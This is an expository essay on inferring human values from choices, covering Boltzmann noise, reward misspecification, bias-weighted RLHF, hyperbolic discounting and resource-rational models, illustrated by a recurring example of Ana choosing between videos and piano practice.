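The learner could also treat each Sunday remark as a choice of the piano, with its own precision. Suppose there are two remarks for the ten evenings. From a starting gap of zero, each choice moves the estimate towards the chosen option in proportion to its precision. The evenings favour videos by a net four choices, so the estimate favours the piano only if a remark has more than twice the precision of an evening. Someone has to decide whether it does. Choosing the precisions that best fit the record would favour the piano here, but only because Ana's remarks never vary, and she might just be repeating what her teacher told her.

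### When the noise assumption is wrong

Using the wrong α for every choice does little harm. If the learner assumes a precision twice the true one, it infers utility differences half as large, but the options stay in the same order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is the only mistake about the noise guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all policies.

Other mistakes, even tiny ones, can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner is wrong by any amount about how heavily the person discounts the future, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. The same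 is true of errors about the effects of the person's actions.

The reason is that the additions to reward that leave behaviour unchanged cancel over a whole course of action only at one discount rate. At a slightly different rate, a small fraction of each addition remains, and because the additions can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can be much larger than the true reward. Small errors in the observed choices can be just as misleading. People with very weak preferences in opposite directions behave almost identically, so a slight misreading can make one look like the other.

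These are worst cases, and a learner that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic. They also construct small errors that ruin the inference, but consider them contrived. They prove that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average mismatch between the assumed and actual choice probabilities. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never turns someone away from it once they prefer it. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this innocuous-sounding condition.

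They also had ten human volunteers play a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. The volunteers misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the learner's model of them matched how they flew, the more accurately it located the pad. Hong and colleagues could measure this accuracy because they had put the pad there themselves, but there is no known answer to check against in the case of Ana's evenings.

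Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated their choosers for the same reason. When a simulated person had a consistent bias, a learner that treated it as noise could do worse than one that kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted chooser walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for it to consider. A learner that assumed noise concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one. Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often did much better when it assumed roughly the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. This favours modelling specific biases, provided someone can identify which bias a person has.

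The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If a neighbour had asked Ana for quiet on seven of the ten evenings, her watching videos on those evenings would not show whether she prefers them to the piano.

The model also depends on what the noise is added to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the formula for people who rate a machine's behaviour. The exponent can contain the reward collected in a clip, the quality of the actions if the machine acts perfectly afterwards, or their quality if it acts as well as the rater expects. Suppose a rater prefers that a car take a long road inland over a short one along a cliff.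 Under the first version, the rater seems to dislike something about the short road itself, while under the third, the rater may only doubt that the car can stay on it. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the machine's abilities.

### Letting a judge set the precision

A different α for each choice can change the verdict, as Ana's Sunday remarks do. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues use this to correct for bias. They ask a language model to judge how likely it is that the preferred answer in each comparison reflects a cognitive bias. If the judge's score for comparison i is D<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and 1, the precision is

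α<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D<sub>i</sub>))).

The threshold θ is the score at which precision falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. For the larger of the two datasets, θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so a score of 0.3 gives a precision of 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05. The formula is nearly all-or-nothing at these settings, and a comparison that scores well above θ hardly counts as evidence.

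The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and the larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter's team reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and trained language models on those preferences. The table gives the share of test questions that each model answered correctly.

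| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Same precision for every comparison | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Precision set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a single precision, the models learned the biased answers almost perfectly. Setting that precision to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made no difference, as expected if changing it only rescales the reward. With the judge, one correct label outweighs three biased ones when its precision is more than three times theirs. The method still helped on CogBias with five biased labels for each correct one, reaching 53.5 percent accuracy. On BRU, the gain over no training could be due to chance, since the test had only 21 questions.

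These results depend on how well the judge recognizes each bias. On CogBias, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognized over 85 percent of the time. For the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used known answers to set up the CogBias judge. They chose k and θ to separate correct from biased preferences on labelled examples, and they reversed the judge's scores for types of bias it tended to get backwards.

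The judge's idea of bias has therefore become the standard, and the Boltzmann formula only adds up Ana's choices with the weights the judge gives them. A judge that treated her videos as a lapse of self-control would lower the precision of those seven evenings. If that precision fell below three sevenths of the precision of the piano evenings, the machine would conclude that she prefers the piano. A judge that attributed her practice only to guilt would instead lower the precision of the three piano evenings and strengthen the case for videos, and her choices give no evidence for one judge over the other.

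Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is convincing for errors like the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, because that judgment violates probability theory. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which BRU also includes, because caring about what one has already spent doesn't violate probability theory.

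## The misinformed or time-inconsistent chooser

A learner can also build particular biases into its model of a person and use her choices to infer which of them she has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They kept the utility function and the Boltzmann formula, and added two defects. The person may hold false beliefs about the world, and she may be time-inconsistent, meaning that she predictably abandons her plans when the time comes to act, even though she has learned nothing new. The learner infers her values, beliefs and biases together.

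The ideal chooser in this model has the person's own utility function, knows the relevant facts and gives no extra weight to rewards that come sooner. A choice is therefore a mistake if better information would have changed it, or if it goes against the person's undiscounted preference, which is how she ranks the options when a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. The advantage over treating mistakes as random noise is that the option she chooses most often need not be the one she values most. One example is a daily smoker who wishes to quit, whose behaviour a learner could predict well without finding out what the smoker values.

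### Hyperbolic discounting

In the hyperbolic discounting model, a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k determines how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she would rather wait the extra day. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Economists often use the simpler present-bias model, which, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), David Laibson introduced as a tractable approximation to the hyperbolic curve.

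For choices that lead to further choices, the model needs two formulas:

P(a) ∝ exp(α EU<sub>s,d</sub>(a))

EU<sub>s,d</sub>(a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU<sub>s′,d+1</sub>(a′)]

The first is the Boltzmann formula with precision α. The second gives the expected utility of action a in situation s at delay d, which is the discounted utility of the action itself plus the average utility of what follows. Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is what she expects to do in it.

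A naive planner expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now, so she predicts a′ using delay d + 1. A sophisticated planner knows that her later self will treat that moment as the present, so she predicts a′ using delay 0. Both use delay 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated planner predicts herself correctly.

The person updates her beliefs and calculates expected utility as a Bayesian would, but she may start from false beliefs that distort the result. The learner considers many combinations of beliefs, utilities, planner, k and α, and computes how probable each is given her actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar joint inference to the choices of language models, and adds lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier actions.

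### The café and the donut shops

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two planners with someone walking to lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop, and a longer route avoids it. Another branch of the donut shop is nearer to where she starts. Each place has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and regrettable afterwards.

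Some invented numbers show how this works. Let k be 1 per step. Donuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short way | 8 | 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82 |
| Café by the long way | 10 | 2/11 + 6/12 = 0.68 |
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 6/5 − 4/6 = 0.53 |
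| Donut shop on the short way | 5 | 6/6 − 4/7 = 0.43 |

A naive planner sets off for the café by the short way. When she reaches the donut shop, donuts are worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, three steps further on, is worth 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7, so she goes in. A sophisticated planner foresees that the short way would end in donuts, which are worth 0.43 to her at the start, so she takes the long way to the café. If there were no long way, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

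The naive planner's walk is a poor choice whatever she likes, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch. The learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the walk puts both a lower and an upper limit on the difference in utility. She must value the café more than donuts, or she would not have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts at the door.

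The long walk is more ambiguous. She may have taken it to avoid temptation. But if it also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

### Testing the model against lay judges

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people draw the same conclusions from such walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that she gave in to temptation on the short walk and avoided it on the long one, and lower ratings to others, such as a wish for variety.

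In the second experiment, 31 people explained the short walk in their own words and 40 explained the long one. They had no evidence about the walker's tastes and did not know whether her beliefs were accurate. The model's three leading explanations of each walk matched theirs. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut shop more than the other, above time inconsistency. The model ranked time inconsistency lower because it produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

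In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54 percent) concluded that she did. A learner that doesn't account for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

The third result is weak evidence for the model. The 0.59 is a degree of confidence and the 54 percent is a share of people (27 of 50), so the fact that they are close means little. If all 50 people had chosen by coin flip, 27 or more would have picked the café about one time in three.

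All three experiments also compared the model's inferences with those of lay judges. The walkers were fictional, so nobody could check what they valued. Agreement with lay judges suggests that the model captures some of the normative assumptions people share. But if people are too quick to see temptation in others, a model that matches their judgments will reproduce that error. Evans and colleagues listed finding a different standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

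### Choices that better information would change

False beliefs are the less controversial of the two defects. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted something else, such as a walk. A learner that allows for ignorance infers that she wanted a drink. The second learner still uses her choice as evidence, but a machine acting for her would override that choice in practice by sending her to an open café, and few people would object.

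False beliefs are harder to identify. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may think it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. Her choice alone does not show which explanation is right, and if she wants the side effects, she has made no mistake.

Because economists cannot separate beliefs from values using choices alone, they often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out false belief as an error model. The alternative is to know the values already. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers could infer professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve because they could assume that a server wants to win the game.

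Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, relied on known values in the same way. Their simulated users had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, a user's memory of the object faded with some probability, and the user then acted as well as possible on the resulting beliefs. Users with moderately bad memories looked at the object for longer or went back to check it, and those with no memory guessed. From these movements, the learner estimated the rate of forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of about 0.01 after 100 steps.

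Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or recommend a move, which carried a higher penalty. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, often reminded moderately forgetful ones, and recommended moves to those who would have forgotten a reminder immediately. The results are encouraging, but the learner already knew the goal, the layout and how memories fade. An assistant to a real person would have to infer the goal as well.

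Dandekar and colleagues tried to change what human raters believed about a self-driving car by showing some of them a video of the car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the car crash favoured caution more often than those who had seen it behave well, though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video.

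A value learner might therefore inform people before asking what they prefer. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the likely consequences of a chatbot's answer and shows them to raters before they judge the answer. But information can mislead, and someone has to choose what to show. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the examples are representative of how the system behaves. This test is reasonable for a car, but it is less clear what would count as a representative sample of a career's consequences.

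### The authority of the patient self

Correcting for discounting is more controversial, because the person may know all the facts. The model of Evans and colleagues assumes that her values are her undiscounted utilities, so whenever her patient and impatient preferences conflict, it treats the patient one as reflecting her values.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a gym example to show why this is an assumption. Joining the gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. The person can go home instead of joining or exercising, for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 per step, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has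 joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

A naive planner therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated one doesn't join. A third kind, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, keeps to her first plan and exercises. Only exponential discounting, where each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, rules out such reversals, and under it all three would do the same. Skalse and Abate conclude that for a time-inconsistent person there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

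The best argument for the patient self is that she prefers what the person prefers when neither option is close. A hyperbolic discounter minds an extra day of waiting less the further away both rewards are, so from far enough ahead she always prefers the larger one. The sophisticated walker also takes a longer route to keep herself away from the donuts, which suggests that she sees her later preference as something to guard against.

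However, the detour may only show that the earlier self acts first. The self at the donut shop might gladly undo the earlier plan, but can't. The earlier self also discounts effort that the later self will have to make. When she joins the gym, she counts an effort of 16 as 8.

The undiscounted standard can also conflict with every preference a person ever has about a choice. Suppose she can have a reward of 4 today or 4.1 in forty years. By this standard, choosing the 4 is a mistake. But if k is 1 per day, she would prefer the 4.1 only if she considered the choice about 1,600 years before the earlier reward, so she will never have that preference in her lifetime.

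A more modest standard would count as mistakes only choices that reverse a preference the person actually had earlier. It would not correct someone who is consistently impatient. Suppose each day of delay cuts a reward to 60 percent of its value for her. A reward of 10 in two days is then worth 3.6 to her today, so she prefers 4 now. She would make the same choice between the two rewards a month ahead. Evans and colleagues' model does not cover her, because its choosers discount hyperbolically or not at all.

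Even the modest standard requires showing that nothing relevant changed in the meantime. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) suggests that people revise how they discount as they learn. In its calculations, people who revise their discounting spend more than they had planned, while those who don't come closer to keeping their plans. A broken plan might therefore be a sign of learning, so it isn't obvious that the earlier preference should take priority.

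### What the choices of a time-inconsistent person reveal

Suppose we accept the patient self's authority and know exactly how the person discounts and how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate prove that we may still be unable to tell what a patient planner would do for her, even if we observe her choices without limit. This holds in nearly every environment where episodes end, unless the patient planner and the person discount the first step of delay equally.

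The gym makes this concrete. The second column of utilities below is constructed to produce the same choices as the first.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Undiscounted total for joining and exercising | 13 | −2 |

In the second account, she enjoys signing up and then feels terrible about being a member, whether or not she exercises. With k = 1, joining and exercising is still worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. Once she has joined, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home. The two accounts therefore predict the same behaviour at both points, for either kind of planner and at any precision. But a patient planner would have her exercise if the first account is true, and stay away from the gym if the second is.

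As with a wrong discount rate, utility differences that her choices could not reveal start to matter once a machine plans with a different form of discounting. The learner has to rule out the second account by assumption, such as the assumption that membership itself has no emotional cost. Evans and colleagues make a similar assumption when they attach utility to the restaurants and keep it constant across walks.

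Predicting a person's behaviour more accurately may not help a learner identify what she values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A learner that models her as enjoying the task predicts 99 percent of her days correctly, and can outperform one that infers her goal but gets a few details wrong. The difference appears only when a shortcut to the goal opens up and she takes it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on predicting what an agent will do in new situations, even when it acts on a model of the world.

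A more realistic error model can also improve prediction without changing the inferred values much. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps that people plan ahead vary with the situation. This raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55 to 65 percent in a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, and from 63 to 72 percent in a driving task with 47 participants. The inferred reward was still consistent with the one from the standard method.

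Even a person's complete policy can fail to determine what they value. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that in such cases people use their experience of temptation and addiction to decide whether someone values what they keep doing. That experience is difficult to turn into a formal assumption.

### Ana's evenings

Suppose Ana discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. Watching a video is worth 4 to her immediately, and practising the piano is worth 10 two days later, when she notices that she plays better. In the evening, she compares 4 with 10/3 (3.33) and prefers the video. Five days ahead, she compares 4/6 (0.67) with 10/8 (1.25) and prefers the piano. With a precision of 1.27, she watches videos on 70 percent of evenings, so hyperbolic discounting fits the record exactly as well as plain noise does.

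A false belief can produce the same evenings. Suppose she doesn't discount at all, but thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that practising will help, when in fact it certainly will. Practising then has an expected utility of 3.33 to her. With videos worth 4 and a precision of 1.27 throughout, the accounts compare as follows:

| Account | True value of practising | Mistaken evenings | Choice on Sunday for Friday evening |
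|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 3.33 | The three with the piano | Video, 70% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 10 | The seven with videos | Piano, 68% |
| False belief | 10 | The seven with videos | Video, 70% |

The last column gives the learner something to test. If Ana's two Sunday remarks count as choices for Friday, they are about five times as probable under hyperbolic discounting as under either of the other accounts. Her response to a binding offer would be better evidence than a remark. Under hyperbolic discounting with these numbers, her preference switches eight hours before the evening, so she would usually agree at breakfast to lock away her screen and usually refuse in the late afternoon. Someone could test for the false belief by showing her recordings of her playing before and after a week of practice.

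If the recordings changed her evenings, she would probably agree that she had been wrong about the piano. If she accepted the lock at breakfast and refused it in the afternoon, without learning anything in between, the learner would have good evidence that she is time-inconsistent. It would still have to assume that her preference at breakfast counts for more than the one in the evening before it could call the seven video evenings mistakes.

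## The resource-rational chooser

For every chooser described so far, thinking takes no time or effort. Even the hyperbolic discounter works out where each route leads before she sets off for lunch. Real people need both time and effort for such calculations, and they often do better to stop early. A resource-rational person makes the best possible use of limited time, memory and computation.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to the mental procedure behind a choice. Of all the procedures h that a person's brain can run, the best is the one that maximizes

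E[U(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or decision that the procedure produces. The second is the value of what the person gives up by running it, which depends on how much time and mental capacity it takes and what else she could have done with them. A heuristic, or mental shortcut, is better than a full calculation whenever the improvement in results from the calculation is worth less than the extra time and mental capacity it uses.

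### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He proposed satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. In an example from Lieder and Griffiths, someone who wants to win at least $5 is offered seven gambles. She sees that the second always pays at least $5.50 and takes it without looking at the other five.

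In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and other computer scientists developed a more exact idea, bounded optimality, for designing machines. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Unlike maximizing expected utility, this standard is always achievable, because it compares only programs the machine can run.

For a person, working out which procedure is best can be harder than the original decision, so trying would use up the effort she meant to save. Lieder and Griffiths reply that she doesn't have to try, because evolution, childhood and practice have already produced most of the procedures she uses. Since these processes are limited too, even a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink.

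### Anchoring as a decision to stop

Anchoring keeps people's estimates too close to the number they started from. It may happen because people stop thinking at the right time, although psychologists usually regard it as a failure to think enough.

Suppose someone has to guess the temperature at which water boils on top of Everest. She starts from 100°C and, with unlimited thought, would settle on 70°C. To use invented numbers, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and she loses 1 point for each degree of error and 2 points for the time each adjustment takes. The first adjustment brings her 6 degrees closer, the second 4.8, and the fifth about 2.5. A sixth would gain slightly less than 2, so she stops at about 80°C. If she lost only 0.5 points per adjustment, she would make twelve and stop at about 72°C. Someone who started from 40°C and lost 2 points per adjustment would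 stop at about 60°C. These errors are systematic, since each person ends up on the side she started from, but thinking longer would not have reduced anyone's error enough to make up for the extra time.

In the published model, the person repeatedly considers a small random change to her estimate, and she is more likely to accept it the more plausible the new value is compared with the current one. After enough steps, her estimates would follow the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would assign. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long before that point, so the best strategy may be to stop while the starting value still influences the estimate. *Pause before action* (2025) applies the same model to judging at a glance whether more than half the squares in a grid are black.

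If this account is right, people should adjust less when taking longer carries a larger penalty. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the idea and concluded that people choose a number of adjustments that comes close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Other studies have found people further from the ideal. Lieder and Griffiths report that, in work on planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but matched the optimal strategy on only about 55 percent of steps. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people collect more evidence than is worth their time. So people do make mistakes by this standard, and some of them come from thinking too much.

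### Inferring goals from limited planning

A value learner also has to allow for how far ahead a person thought before she acted. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. She may also carry out a step incorrectly or briefly confuse her goal with a similar one.

In one puzzle, a character in a maze wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Human observers and the model both inferred that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, because a perfect planner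 who wanted the red gem would be unlikely to get stuck. In another puzzle, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer". Observers inferred that the character was trying to spell "pear", while the Boltzmann learner favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 scenes from each puzzle. The model's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 in the maze (18 observers) and 0.86 in the block puzzle (27 observers). The Boltzmann learner also did well in the block puzzle when the character could undo a planning mistake in a move or two. Noise apparently models small, quickly corrected errors well enough, but not short-sightedness that puts the goal out of reach. As with the donut shops, the correlations measure only agreement with human observers.

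Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's goals together with her inference budget, which is how much she thinks before acting. They describe an agent that goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue one are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when finding a route to the orange star takes more search, even though the route hasn't become longer. A small inference budget explains this change. A Boltzmann model doesn't predict it, because in that model only the true values of the options matter.

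Trying every possible budget would normally be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people reason with an algorithm that can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A single long run of the algorithm then also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44 percent of their next moves exactly, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the agents' search budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. This is a warning for value learning, because the agents' values were harder to recover than their budgets even though the agents planned exactly as the learner assumed.

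In human chess, the method predicted 44.2 percent of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8 percent predicted by an existing way of modelling differences between players. The inferred budgets did rise with players' ratings and with the time allowed per move, which suggests that they measure something real about how much players think. But the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can infer what people want.

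More recent work extends the approach to other limits:

- **Attention.** *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers what people tend to overlook from how they act. It draws on the theory that people plan with a simplified picture of the world that leaves out whatever isn't worth their attention.
- **Information.** Rawat and Rust describe a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which people pay a cost to find out what situation they are in.
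- **Robot learning.** *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lets a robot infer the purpose of a few demonstrations, including subgoals and the order of steps, while allowing for imperfect planning of both the task and the movements.
- **Choosing what to observe.** *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects the situations that would reveal most about how a person plans, on the grounds that learning rewards alone generally doesn't reveal this.

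However, a limit on thinking is not necessarily efficient. Jacob and colleagues infer how far ahead someone searched, but not whether she was right to stop there. To call her resource-rational, a learner also has to know what she would have gained by thinking longer and how much time and effort that would have taken.

### A reason to stop or an obstacle to remove

Even a learner that knows both can treat the effort of thinking in two ways. If it treats the effort as a good reason to think less, an efficient shortcut is not a mistake, and there is nothing to override. If it treats the effort as an obstacle, the effort explains why the person fell short of what she wanted, and a machine that can compute easily should choose what she would have chosen with more thought.

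Suppose, as before, that a video is worth 4 to Ana and practising is worth 10, but that she neither discounts the future nor holds false beliefs. Each evening she has to work out that practising is worth 6 more, and when she is tired, the effort is as bad for her as losing 7. If she doesn't think about it, she watches a video.

| | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Watching a video without thinking | 4 |
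| Working it out, then practising | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Practising after a machine has worked it out | 10 |

If the effort of thinking counts as a reason, the seven video evenings are correct. The three piano evenings are mistakes if thinking took the full 7 in effort each time, because she did more thinking than the answer was worth. If she was less tired on those evenings and thinking took only 5, practising left her with 5, and all ten evenings are correct.

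If the effort of thinking is an obstacle, a machine acting for her would choose the piano every evening, overriding her seven video choices in practice. It could still use those choices as evidence of how much effort thinking takes when she is tired. The learner infers the same utilities and the same effort in both cases, so observing more of her choices could not settle which treatment is right.

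The maze shows why it is unsatisfactory to treat the effort of planning only as a reason to plan less. Looking a few steps ahead may be efficient on average, in which case the character who got stuck used a good procedure and was unlucky. But an observer who knew about the second door should still have pointed it out. Most people who use a navigation system are similarly glad that it finds the route for them.

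In chess, by contrast, a machine that supplied the moves a player would have found with more thought would win her more games but, for most players, spoil them. Thinking is part of why they play, so a learner that counts it as a cognitive cost gets their values wrong. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* explains that resource-rational models include cognitive costs in the person's utility function. A machine that uses such a function has to work out which of these costs disappear when it does the thinking, and whether the person wants them to.

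It also has to decide how much extra thought to supply. No amount short of unlimited thought is a natural stopping point, and a chooser with unlimited thought is the expected-utility maximizer, whose suitability as the ideal is disputed.

A machine can often avoid choosing for the person by giving her the result of the calculation. Jacob and colleagues suggest a hint at the start of the route to the orange star, and Lieder and Griffiths suggest decision aids and training in better shortcuts. Lieder, Griffiths and others have also used the framework to design incentives that counter procrastination. Reminding Ana that practising is worth more to her would spare her the effort of working that out and leave the choice with her. It would also test the diagnosis, because if she believed the reminder and still watched videos on seven evenings in ten, that effort could not have been the explanation.

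There is already some reason to doubt it. Ana faces the same choice every evening, so if she could remember the answer, giving up 7 once would gain her 6 on every later evening. Lieder and Griffiths count this kind of lasting benefit in the value of thinking. Her Sunday remarks suggest she has already worked out the answer. The effort of overriding a habit may be what stops her in the evening, and a machine can't take over that effort by calculating faster. Lieder and Griffiths also include this effort among the costs of deciding.

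### Whether the cost term can excuse anything

Any procedure is resource-rational if every alternative is assigned a high enough cost. This resembles the planner that returns the same policy whatever the reward, and it leaves the learner with the same problem. Ana's video evenings are consistent with piano being worth 6 more than a video and a thinking cost of 7, or with piano being worth 1 more and a thinking cost of 2. They are also consistent with piano being worth less than a video and no thinking cost.

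Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made a similar objection in a commentary published with the article by Lieder and Griffiths. They argued that researchers appeal to limited time in one study, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third, and that nothing restricts what counts as a limit. They proposed using one measure throughout, the amount of information a person can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths replied that some limits concern how much computation a person can do with information she already has.

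Their main defence is that researchers have to measure the costs independently or test them on behaviour not used to estimate them. They accept that a shortcut can be a standard for judging people only once someone has established the limits that justify it. They also admit that such measurements are difficult and that researchers often choose the costs that best fit the behaviour they want to explain. This is a good answer for a laboratory, where an experimenter can change the penalty for taking longer and see whether people adjust less. A learner that only watches Ana can't run that experiment. It would need to see, for example, whether she practises more often after a restful afternoon, and even then it would have to rule out that she enjoys the piano more when rested.

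Another commentator, Matteo Colombo, asked why anyone ought to be resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths write that they did not design resource rationality as a new standard for assessing people's judgements, but elsewhere they call it a more realistic standard than the classical ones. In their reply to Colombo, they justify it with expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind maximizes utility within its limits. Disputes about that theory, including whether the Allais choices are mistakes, therefore also apply to resource rationality.

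### Which environment, and whose goals

Whether a procedure counts as efficient depends on the range of situations over which its performance is averaged. Other critics pointed to memory failures that limited capacity alone can't explain. Lieder and Griffiths replied that human memory may suit the problems that mattered most in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, at the expense of tasks like memorizing a ten-digit number. They also argued that a few bad results can't refute a claim about average performance. Some researchers similarly explain sunk-cost behaviour as a way of coping with limited memory.

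These replies defend the theory as psychology but make it harder to use as a standard for value learning. A habit of taking the nearest pleasant thing might have served people well before anyone could stream endless videos. Ana's habit is efficient for that older environment but may not be for her living room. When a sound procedure doesn't suit a situation, Lieder and Griffiths recommend changing how the problem is presented. That advice is sensible, but it relies on the normative assumption that the present situation is the one that matters.

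Armstrong and Mindermann raise a deeper problem about goals. They accept that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases as optimal in an ancestral environment, which would give a starting point for guessing how people plan. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A learner that looked for the utility function to which human shortcuts are best adapted might find something like reproductive success, as Christiano also feared, instead of Ana's reasons for practising the piano.

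Lieder and Griffiths say that the utility function should encode the organism's goals, but also that we should judge people's rationality by their own goals and preferences. If a learner follows the second suggestion and puts Ana's own values into the formula, it has much less reason to expect her shortcuts to be efficient, because evolution did not select them to serve those values.

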